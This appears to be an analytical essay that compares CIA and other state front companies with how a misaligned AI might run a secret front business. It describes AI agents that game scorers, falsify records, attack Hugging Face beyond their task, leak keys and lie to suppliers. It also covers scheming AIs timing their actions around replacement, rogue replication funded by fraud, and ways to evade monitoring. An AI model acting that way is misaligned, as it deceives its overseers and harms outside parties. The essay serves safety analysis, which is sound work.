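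In May 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had already noted in its *February 2026 Progress Report* that the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones.

Time-horizon estimates depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

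Later figures are scarce. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough range of 8 minutes to an hour for OpenAI's newest public model, on tasks it had to do without writing out its reasoning. That condition is much harder than METR's, so the two figures can't be compared. The range is also uncertain because Astra scored near the top of the test.

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 16 hours would take about seven doublings, or about two and a half years at METR's rate. If the trend held, models would succeed at year-long tasks half the time by around the end of 2028.

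Even then, a one-year horizon would not show that a model could run a company for a year. METR's tasks have a definite end and an answer to submit. A company's manager has to notice what needs doing, often without being told, and deal with the effects of earlier decisions. Luna, the AI that runs Andon Market, lost track of its own attendance policy, although each message about a late arrival was easy to answer. A 50% success rate would also be a serious problem for a front company when a single mistake, such as giving a bank two conflicting accounts of its business, could expose it.

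The measure could also understate an AI's prospects. Much of a manager's work consists of short jobs, such as paying an invoice or answering a supplier, and good records can connect them. Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a simulated year, resembles this work more than a long coding task does.

### Does the goal survive the work?

An AI agent can manage a company for a long time, finish every task competently, and still drift from the company's original purpose. Researchers call this goal drift.

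*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how far AI agents drifted from an assigned goal when they were exposed to competing goals, or when they first had to pursue another goal as a means to an end. It compared their behaviour with a neutral baseline, in runs that could exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a novel. All of the agents drifted more when the work required them to adapt over a long period and something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. The likely cause was that the agents increasingly copied patterns in the text in front of them as it grew.

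Newer models keep to their goals better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent ones mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when an agent had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, it often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

This second finding matters more for a front company, because an AI's memory of a long project consists largely of notes and logs. Each new session starts by reading them, so a mistake about the project's purpose could pass from one session to the next without anyone deciding on it. Crypto AG's German owners drifted towards profit in a similar way, but they had partners who kept objecting. An AI could have copies of itself check each other, but copies reading the same notes might make the same mistake.

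The experiments test how well an agent keeps to a goal in its instructions. A misaligned AI's goals would come from its training and would be present in every session, whatever its notes contained. Those goals might therefore be steadier than instructed ones, but the experiments don't test that.

*Inherited Goal Drift* points out that AI agents' inability to pursue a goal steadily over long periods currently reduces the risk of deception. An agent that never forgets its employer's instructions is a better shop manager, but the same ability would help a misaligned agent keep up a cover story.

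### How long does a model last?

Developers seldom keep a model in service for more than a few years. Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. It released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it.

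A company can keep a model's weights after retiring it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly or used heavily in-house. The promise lasts for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", as quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic also interviews models about their retirement. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

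Stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that developers usually shut older models down entirely because the cost of running them grows with their number. Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3, which was popular, but has made no similar commitment for later models. A front company run by a model would lose its manager when that model was retired, even if the weights were kept.

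The company could carry on under another model. Andon Labs has used at least two Claude models to run Luna, and the shop stayed open through the change. In an AI-run front, the new model would read its predecessor's files and learn of the business's secret purpose. It might pursue that purpose, ignore it or report it to a human.

Some evidence suggests that a new model would continue a deception its predecessors had begun. The hedge-fund agents tended to adopt their predecessors' behaviour, and in AISI's cyber exercise some agents followed instructions that earlier ones had left for reusing fake accounts. But those agents were in the middle of a task and used what they found, so neither case shows what a newly trained model would do if it discovered a long-running deception it had no part in.

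A state has the same difficulty in a milder form. The German officials who left Crypto AG in 1993 had inherited the operation from people who wanted it more than they did. But an intelligence service chooses and trains the people who will take over. Crypto's owners asked friendly services for candidates. Swedish intelligence put forward Widman, and the CIA valued his affinity for the United States even more than his standing as a cryptologist. When a misaligned AI runs on its developer's servers, the developer chooses its successor, and will try to make the next model different if it has noticed anything wrong.

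None of this would constrain an AI whose weights had escaped its developer's control. It would have no retirement date, but it would have to keep finding computing power to run.

### Act early or wait?

Whether a misaligned AI would want to wait depends on what it expects to gain. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the closely related case of models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. He argues that this makes sense for a model only if its goals extend beyond its current training, those goals are likely to survive further training, and its attempt to gain power would come soon enough to matter to it and be likely enough to succeed.

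A model that expects its developer to replace it soon has only a year or two to get what it wants. If it also expects its developer to get better at detecting misaligned models, it may have a better chance of succeeding now than later. A front company suits such an AI badly because a company needs time to become credible. The AI might prefer to divert money from a business it already runs, or to seize computing power while it can.

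Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris base a proposal on this pressure in *Making deals with early schemers*. They use "early schemers" to mean AIs that conspire against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over the world. Such an AI might have no other good options, so it might accept payment for cooperating and admitting that it is misaligned, though a stronger AI probably would not.

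One argument that an AI could wait for years is that a copy of a model does not age, tire or need promotion. The strain of keeping a secret like Crypto AG's would not drive it to drink, and it would not resent years under a false identity like those Russian officers spent as consultants or jewellers. Someone could store it for ten years and restart it with exactly the same goals.

An intelligence officer is often better at the job at fifty than at thirty, because he has kept learning. A model stored for ten years would stay the same while newer models, and the checks that people build with them, improved. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling every few months, so even two years could leave an old model badly outmatched. A waiting copy that kept running could learn by keeping notes, but somebody might notice it.

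An AI's choice between acting early and waiting depends on whether it expects something that shares its goals, either itself or a successor, to be running later and able to act.

Whether an AI should wait depends heavily on whether its successors would share its goals, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI sees a 50% chance that its developer will replace it within a year. If no successor would share its goals, waiting has a 50% chance of achieving nothing, so it is worthwhile only if a year would otherwise more than double the AI's prospects. If the AI thinks a successor would take up the same aim 80% of the time, the aim has a 90% chance of surviving the year (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). Waiting is then worthwhile if prospects would otherwise improve by more than about 11%.

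*Making deals with early schemers* gives two reasons why the aim might not survive. An AI with self-regarding preferences, one that cares about what happens to itself in particular, gains nothing from a successor's success, however similar the two are. And if the developer failed to give the AI its intended goals, there is no obvious reason why the AI, under tighter constraints, would do better at passing its own goals to the next model.

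A commenter on the post, which was published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, countered that an AI might expect misaligned AIs to arrive at similar values once they had thought them through. It would then have some reason to trust a successor it had never met. It is unknown whether any real model expects this.

Experiments so far are only weak evidence that an AI would act early rather than wait. The Claude models that resisted replacement in Anthropic's tests had no other recourse, so they had little reason to wait. A patient model would have behaved well in the same tests, leaving researchers nothing to report.

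Developers can influence whether an AI has reason to wait, though their options can have opposite effects. Keeping the weights of retired models gives an AI some hope of running again, and so less reason to hurry. Changing the training data between generations would make successive misaligned models less likely to share goals. That would make it harder for a long plan to continue from one model to the next, but an AI that knew about it would have more reason to act before it was replaced.

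An AI offered payment to come forward might not trust the offer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that humans can complete soon, in a way the AI can verify, over promises that people would have to keep for years. A model due to be retired next year is in much the same position as someone who helps an AI in return for a promise.

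## Who pays when the front loses money?

Someone has to pay a front company's rent while it waits to be used. Most of the CIA's proprietaries never earned enough to cover theirs, but Congress funded the agency every year. An AI-run front would have no such income, so the AI would have to earn the money, persuade someone to provide it, or steal it. It might also have to pay by the hour for the computers it runs on.

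### What the CIA's companies earned

Staff of the Church Committee (1976) listed 399 proprietaries from 1952 to 1974, with the highest value each had reached in the CIA's books. The one code-named BGSPEED never exceeded $2,200, while DTPILLAR (the Asia Foundation, a grant-giving body) reached $7.1 million. At the end of 1974, the largest entity was worth about $31.8 million and the smallest $400.

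Only two groups of companies had made significant profits: Air America with its sister companies, and the insurance companies that paid agents' pensions. Many of the others traded just enough to look like businesses. A CIA employee in Latin America sold sporting goods through a company that made $3,367 in sales in its first year, roughly $20,000 in today's money. An East Asian agent who exported goods to Latin America sold $1,000 worth in a year. A one-lawyer firm in New York earned a $20,000 fee for settling a case, but the agency usually paid most of its costs too.

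The low sales were partly deliberate. The CIA limited its companies' trade to what their cover needed, so that they would not take much business from private firms. It could accept a shop that sold almost nothing, as long as the officer working there was useful. An AI that set up a company to pay for computing power would need the company to bring in money.

Some state fronts made money. Crypto AG sold cipher machines at a profit in the 1970s and 1980s, and the CIA and its West German partners split the proceeds. But Crypto was a successful manufacturer before they bought it, and American codebreakers helped design its products.

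### Air America's customers

Air America began as an airline that flew supplies into inland China. In 1949 its owners told the CIA that they would have to close without help. According to Senate pages that the CIA released with its own history of the company, the agency advanced them $750,000 against future flights, and the money had run out by about January 1950. The owners returned to Washington early that year and again in the summer, still short of cash. The CIA then bought the airline, partly to keep its planes from the Chinese Communists.

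At its peak, Air America had about $50 million in assets and more than 5,000 employees. Its profits came mostly from US government contracts, which the CIA helped it get. In the mid-1950s, when the airline was losing money, the CIA asked the Air Force to consider the agency's interest when awarding contracts. Enough of that work would let the CIA keep large aircraft ready without a subsidy from its own budget. The CIA also told the US Forest Service that it owned another air company, and asked for contracts that would make the company look more commercial.

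These airlines earned revenue from real flights, but some of it was an indirect subsidy, because other government departments had a reason to hire them that was unrelated to price or service.

Lawrence Houston, the CIA's former general counsel, told the Senate committee that proprietaries should be a last resort, and that the agency had learned this "the hard way". They were also difficult to sell. The CIA searched hard for buyers for the Air America group but found one only for its maintenance business in Taiwan. It sold the rest piece by piece and expected to raise as much as $25 million in all, which would go to the Treasury.

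Southern Air Transport, another CIA airline, found a buyer at the end of 1973. The sale brought in $6.47 million, but the agency received only $3.345 million in cash, including a $1.2 million arbitration award from a dispute over an aircraft that the company had later sold. The buyer paid the remaining $3.125 million to Air America to settle a debt that Southern owed it. A group of Southern's employees sued over the sale, and a court dismissed the case in July 1974.

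### The cost of hiding a subsidy, and of ending one

The CIA funded its proprietaries from its annual budget. The companies' books recorded the money as something a normal firm would receive, such as payment for shares or income from sales.

Investigators could still find the source of a state front's money. In August 1964 the Internal Revenue Service told Wright Patman, a congressman who chaired a committee on small business, that the J. M. Kaplan Fund, a genuine charitable foundation, had passed on CIA money. According to a declassified CIA history, the agency had kept using the fund for two years after learning that the tax authorities were investigating it for fraud. An AI-run front that supported itself through sales would have no sponsor to find, but if it used stolen money, investigators could follow the trail to the theft.

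A government can also pay for the orderly closure of a front. MuckRock's *What happens when the CIA shuts down a front organization?* describes what the agency did in 1967, when a government committee made it stop secretly funding private groups. Some groups, including the Asia Foundation, already had enough money set aside to wind down and bring staff home from abroad if they suddenly lost CIA support. The agency also gave the foundation more than a year's funding in advance, to keep it going until other government money arrived. Staff who know their trip home will be paid for have less reason to panic or reveal secrets when things go wrong.

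### Twelve new companies, ten of them closed

After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA had money to try non-official cover on a larger scale. It created as many as 12 front companies between 2002 and 2004, most posing as consulting firms or similarly unremarkable businesses. They cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA spy plan for post-9/11 era crumbles* (2008), which works out to at least about $17 million each. Each company was to employ six to nine intelligence officers plus support staff, whereas earlier fronts had often been consultancies of one or two people.

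The CIA closed all but two of the companies. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the companies were in the wrong places and the wrong trades. One was in Portugal, although its main targets were in North Africa. A business consultant had no obvious reason to be near a mosque in Hamburg, where the CIA hoped to find people who knew about terrorist groups. Because so many officers worked for one company, a single mistake could also expose them all.

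A defender of the plan said critics had missed that the companies were only bases, and that officers had to use other false names when they travelled to meet their targets. He said the CIA had repeatedly spent millions on a front and then lost it because a risky operation led the local police to the company. All these accounts come from unnamed officials on both sides of what one called a very bitter fight, and the CIA declined to answer questions about the companies.

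Nobody in the article blamed the failure on a shortage of money. The CIA's large budget did not prevent it, but it let the agency try again with a new series of covers that had narrower targets. An AI without a sponsor could hardly afford one failure on this scale. It could set up many small companies instead, since registering one is cheap, but each would need some of the AI's attention and a way to pay its bills.

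### What an AI earned from a vending machine

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, an experiment to test whether an AI could run a profitable business, with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

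In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools for tracking stock and costs, and added another agent as its chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money. Anthropic thought that making Claudius follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, had helped a lot. The chief executive helped less, because it approved most requests for lenient treatment.

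Customers could still persuade the agent to give away its money. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). A front company has to deal with strangers, some of whom would try the same thing.

Models look better in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated version of the business. According to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, a model in the second edition runs the business for a simulated year, negotiates with suppliers and copes with disruptions, and its score depends on its final bank balance.

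In the first edition of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business released in February 2025, each model began with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,200 over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model also had runs that collapsed, and in one of them the agent tried to report its $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on the second edition, well above the previous best. The two editions differ, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but newer models clearly do better at this kind of work.

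The agents did not always earn the money honestly. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) mentions an agent in the simulation that promised refunds it never sent and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Its customers were simulated, but a real company that kept its customers' refunds would get complaints. Those could give a bank or a regulator a reason to look at the company, which a front would probably want to avoid.

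### Andon Market's accounts

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, is a harder test because the customers and the money are real. Luna started with $100,000, and the lab's founders signed a lease for $7,500 a month, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). About five months later the balance was $61,186, according to LobsterBlog, a newsletter discussing a Time magazine report. A reporter from the news site SFGate who visited in September put it at about $60,000.

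The budget had therefore fallen by $38,814, or about $7,800 a month. At that rate, the rest would last about eight months.

But that monthly fall is suspiciously close to the monthly rent. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If Luna's budget paid it, all the other costs, including stock, painters and builders, wages and Luna's own computing, exceeded the shop's income by only $1,314. Yet SFGate reported that the shop's revenue was far below its computing bill alone. The budget would have fallen further if it had covered everything, so Andon Labs is almost certainly paying at least one of the big bills separately. Since the lab guarantees the staff's pay, it may be covering the wages, the rent or both, but the public accounts don't show which.

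The answer matters a good deal for how long the shop could survive alone:

| | Luna's budget pays the rent | Andon Labs pays the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fall in Luna's budget | $7,763 | $7,763 |
| Rent on top of that | $0 | $7,500 |
| Monthly loss | $7,763 | $15,263 |
| How long $61,186 would last without the lab | 7.9 months | 4.0 months |

If the lab also pays the wages, even four months is too long.

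The three-year lease totals $270,000, nearly three times Luna's starting funds, so the landlord had to rely on either the lab or the shop's future success. Luna seems to have understood the problem. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days into the project, Luna said that novelty would bring people in once but would not sustain a three-year lease.

In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna said it could make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and the shop still wasn't profitable in September. Bloomberg reported in the spring, according to a Ukrainian summary, that the shop had lost about $13,000 and that Luna expected to break even at about $500 a day. That would be $15,000 a month in sales, half of which would go on rent before the shop had paid for its goods. Luna had also applied for credit.

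The losses are weak evidence of what an AI could earn if it sought only profit, because the lab wanted other things from the shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) called it "part store and part social experiment". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for the startup behind it. Many human-run gift shops paying $7,500 in rent also fail, and nobody ran a matching shop for comparison. Still, Luna's choice of stock was odd (it kept ordering candles), and the SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon.

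Andon Market's finances look rather like those of a CIA proprietary. A parent organisation covers the costs the shop can't, because it wants something other than profit. The sporting-goods seller in Latin America could stay open on $3,367 in yearly sales for as long as the CIA had a use for him, as Luna's shop can for as long as Andon Labs finds it useful. An AI-run front with the same sales and no parent would have to close within months.

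### A café and a mug shop

Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, started with a smaller budget and spent it faster. By 11 May 2026, less than a month after opening, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. Brooks notes that much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs, so the first month is a poor guide to a normal one.

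Some of the rest went on things the café couldn't use. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Willison, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. A member of Andon Labs' staff thought Mona was forgetting its earlier orders, much as Luna forgot its staff handbook. A proper stock list could easily fix this kind of waste, and the later phase of Project Vend suggests such fixes work.

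The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis tested an agent in a position closer to a front's, since it had to make a sale to keep running. The agent named itself Cassandra, or Cass, and they gave it email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that Cass designed a mug with a programmers' joke on it and opened an online shop without being shown how. The team then told Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass sent out many messages and posts, pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London and told a newspaper's technology editor about the deadline, but sold nothing.

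Cass, the AI agent, could open a shop without help, which is most of what a front needs to look like a business. Finding customers was much harder, and the threat of deletion didn't improve the agent's ability to do it. The experiment covered only one night and one mug, so it can't show that an AI is unable to make a living. Most people would also struggle to sell a novelty mug to strangers overnight.

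Fry, posing as an engineer called George, told the agent Cass that its memory was about to disappear and that it could recover only by disclosing everything. Although the team had warned Cass not to share anything sensitive with George, the agent gave him its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. Anyone could have used them to run up bills in Cass's name.

### Paying for its own thinking

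Cass's first attempt to buy something also went badly. Fry's team asked it to buy 50 paperclips. It found a low price but couldn't get past the seller's checks against automated buyers, and it used more than $100 of computing trying.

An intelligence officer earns the same salary in a busy week as in a quiet one. An AI agent's costs rise with every message it reads and every plan it reconsiders, so a difficult customer costs more than an easy one even if neither buys anything. Splitting the work among several agents can raise costs further. Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' businesses as having a lead agent that acts as chief executive and others under it that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries.

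Who pays depends on where the model runs. If the AI is a customer's agent running on its developer's servers, the customer pays. An AI that had escaped with its own weights would need to rent or own hardware. If it needed, for example, one server with eight AI chips that each rented for $2 an hour, a 730-hour month would cost $11,680, more than Andon Market's rent. But one server can run many copies of a model at once, so an AI with ten small companies might pay little more for computing than an AI with one. The price of running a model of a given ability has also fallen steeply over the past few years.

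An AI-run front could save money by operating as an online consultancy, which needs no shop, stock or staff to serve customers. The CIA's simplest registered companies generally had $5,000 or less in capital and used a lawyer's office as their address. If a front like that only had to exist, it might cost an AI less each month than the AI's computing does. The front's income would then have to come from the AI's other activities.

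### Stealing the budget

An AI whose front loses money could turn from trade to crime. In November 2024 METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication, in which AIs escape human control, copy themselves and earn money to buy more computing power. One of its examples was a common fraud in which criminals pose by email as a company's boss or supplier and ask for a payment. METR estimated that if rogue AIs took 5% of the money made from this fraud, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

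The 5% was an assumption. The FBI counted about $2.9 billion in reported American losses to this kind of fraud in 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million, so the estimate also depends on victims in other countries or unreported losses. The estimate leaves out the share that criminals pay to the people who move the money. The analysis found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AIs, but its authors disagreed about how worrying the scenario is.

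The AI side of the argument has become stronger since then. METR's 50% time horizon for the best models has grown from less than an hour to at least 16 hours, and agents have broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The financial side has changed less. Stolen money has to go into an account with a holder, and identity checks were among the hardest obstacles for models in AISI's 2025 RepliBench tests. Human gangs use AI too, so an AI would be competing with criminals who have the same tools, as well as bank accounts and faces to show at identity checks.

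North Korea shows that a large operation can fund itself by stealing. In February 2025 its hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. But North Korea relies on human brokers to convert cryptocurrency into money it can spend, and those brokers know that a government is behind the business and will bring them more work.

An AI could take computing power directly instead of buying it. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent they were training, called ROME, had begun to mine cryptocurrency on their chips without being told to. They noticed because of security alerts about unusual network traffic. This required no bank account, but the agent was using its owners' hardware, so they could stop it as soon as they found out.

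An agent that already runs a business has a simpler way to fund a hidden aim. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform for handing a whole company to AI agents with access to its email, telephone and banking. It is a research preview with a waiting list. An agent that went astray inside such a company would have real customers and a working bank account from the first day. It could take a little money each month and describe it as software costs, which much of it would be. The owner would still pay, and owners tend to look closely at a company that loses money for no clear reason.

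## What would an AI-run front have that a state's lacks?

An AI running a front could use copies of itself to do most of the desk work that officers and support staff would otherwise do, paying for computing time instead of salaries. The copies could work at any hour, write in most widely spoken languages and manage many companies at once.

A state can get much of this too by using the same models, but it has more trouble finding staff it can trust with the secret. Crypto AG's owners couldn't just tell their engineers to leave the weak designs alone, because each person they told might talk. In an AI-run front, every copy that answered letters or kept the books could know what the company was for, and none would retire and publish an account of it.

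### What a clerk would cost

If the eight-chip server that would rent for $11,680 a month could run 20 copies of a model at once, each copy would cost $584 a month, or 80 cents an hour. Each would work all 730 hours of the month, compared with about 167 for a full-time employee.

The figure of 20 is an assumption, and the saving shrinks if the copies have too little to do, because a rented server costs the same when idle. Andon Market's computing bill was far larger than its revenue, even though it had only one AI manager.

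An AI-run front would have a clear advantage in languages. An intelligence service has to find or train people who can write like natives, while one model can correspond with a Brazilian registry and a Hungarian supplier on the same afternoon. The ability to work at night is less useful, since banks, registries and most suppliers keep office hours.

Cheap clerical work also doesn't make the rest of a front cheaper. A hundred companies still need a hundred sets of papers, each with a real person's name on it. One person can serve many companies, as Christina Chapman did for the North Korean programmers, but the FBI could then shut down her whole laptop farm by searching one house.

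### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence that copies of an AI can organise themselves without human direction comes from a test OpenAI was running in July 2026 to see how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to have no contact with the others. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, which the designers had not intended. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help on a shared service inside OpenAI's research network, where other agents found it.

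According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

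More than 50 agents joined within hours of the first message. About ten hours in, a newcomer with the same task as the founder received a file of the founder's research and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

Agents also gave up their own chances of success for the group. Some of the experiments would probably ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and pressed them to volunteer. One agent had doubts but decided, "We should obey collective." METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

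Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Activity peaked on Saturday, 11 July.

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The group never found the general way to cheat it was looking for, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

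Unlike the staff of a front company, the agents in July dealt with almost no outsiders, had no cover story to maintain, and worked together for days rather than years. But they did show that copies can recruit one another, divide up work and hand it on without a human in charge, which is most of what a head office does for its branches.

### What the agents wrote down

No agent told a human. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered reporting the others. One reasoned that there was no user to notify. Another posted its concern about an exposed key on the message board, as if the board were the proper authority. A third decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but alerted no one.

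On this evidence, an AI-run front would have less to fear from defectors than the CIA had from Philip Agee. But the agents in the test had no obvious way to report anything, so the result may reflect the test's design as much as the agents' loyalty. A developer could give its agents a reporting channel.

However, the agents left a record that no group of officers would. OpenAI had stored their reasoning as well as their actions, and gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. This let the investigators see which agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task, and why they went ahead. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were carrying out the attack.

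Agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had managed to rewrite its earlier history, but couldn't rule this out. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and very rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, thinks this made the record unusually revealing. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she argues that the agents could easily have hidden more if they had been concerned about human investigators, and that later groups may hide more. She thinks the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. A commenter on her post suggested more simply that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and secrecy helped. Under either reading, an AI running a secret company would have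 a stronger reason than these agents did to keep its plans out of anything a developer might read.

The cost of reading the record gives some idea of what AI clerical labour costs in bulk. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days on site, mostly to have AI agents do the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, which is a guess, each was as long as about 30 novels, and a person who read a novel in eight hours would need more than 150 working years to read them all. The AI agents would then have cost a little over a dollar for each hour of human reading they replaced.

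They were poor readers. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages that were often hard to follow. METR thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of their errors. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

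### Storing a record and reading it

OpenAI had evidence of messages between its agents weeks before it understood what was happening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note between agents to 12 May, during training. Later that month, a team at the company noticed an agent using a message board, but the people who handled the July security incident did not know what this meant.

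According to OpenAI's separate technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the company took the service offline. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. An alert on 19 July led to the discovery, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

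OpenAI argues that the monitoring it uses with its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. This claim is hypothetical and comes from the company whose safeguards failed. It still matters for an AI-run front, because an agent that took over a customer's shop would be running under that monitoring. But an agent paying invoices might attract less attention than one attacking a computer network.

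### Depending on whoever runs the computers

In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the central coordinators METR had identified. The investigators don't know why. The attack slowed, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

Whoever controls the computers running an AI front's agents could switch them all off at once, which no outsider can do to a state's intelligence officers. The CIA's officers in Tokyo lost their cover together in 1988, but the agency could still bring them home and employ them elsewhere. The July agents existed only as long as OpenAI's computers ran them. After the incident, the company deactivated the main model, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it.

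An AI that had escaped with its weights would no longer depend on its developer, but it would need another host. A company that rents out computers might not inspect what its customers run, but it sees who pays and can cut off service over an unpaid bill or a court order. An AI with its own hardware would need a building and an electricity account in somebody's name. It could spread itself over several hosts to avoid losing everything at once, but it would then have more suppliers to satisfy.

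Shutting down the agents does not necessarily remove the behaviour. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it wiped the old message board, but agents that had been trained while that board was in use created a new one. OpenAI believes the habit of contacting each other grew out of earlier training in teamwork, then appeared in a setting where nobody had asked for it. A developer would have to retrain the model to remove a habit like this.

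### Hundreds of websites from one pattern

A state that builds all its fronts the same way can lose many of them through one mistake. From about 2004 to 2013, the CIA ran hundreds of websites that looked like ordinary news, sports or weather pages but contained a hidden way for informants to send messages. Reuters reported in *America's Throwaway Spies* (2022) that the agency mass-produced these sites for informants it had not fully vetted or who had limited access to secrets, and saved custom-made tools for those it valued most.

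Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, helped Reuters examine the system. Its researchers started from a single site and used public archives to identify 885 sites with high confidence, in at least 29 languages. The sites shared similar code, and some had consecutive internet addresses that belonged to apparently fictitious American companies. Citizen Lab judged that a motivated amateur could probably have mapped the network. Yahoo News had reported in 2018 that Iran and China had penetrated a CIA communications system of this kind, and that informants had died as a result.

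The CIA expanded its network by repeating itself, and the repetition exposed it. An AI could in principle avoid the most obvious repetition, because it can write new text for every company with little extra effort. Varying its judgement across companies would be harder. When Andon Labs replayed Luna's generous assessment of a weak job applicant, every run produced the same conclusion.

The July agents also had the same ideas independently. On 9 July one of them created a personal mailbox on the message board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent invented the mailbox again, apparently without having seen the first. They shared mistakes too, although the message board helped to spread them. The agents had worked out the correct answers to their tasks early on, but many believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They spent days trying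 to get round this check, and broke into another company to do so. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary.

Once investigators know what to look for, they can search all the developer's records for it. A simple text search for the message board's location found 1,196 transcripts, and METR estimates that the agents in its collection account for well over 95% of what the group posted there. Brazil's police, by contrast, had to do much of their search for Russian officers by hand.

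Investigators who hold a copy of the model can also put it in the front's position to see what it does, which no police force can do with a foreign officer. If the AI stole its weights from a developer, the developer would still have the original. METR could not run this kind of test in August because OpenAI had locked the main model away, and the method would work less well on an AI that had built up years of its own notes.

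### Is a group of copies one actor?

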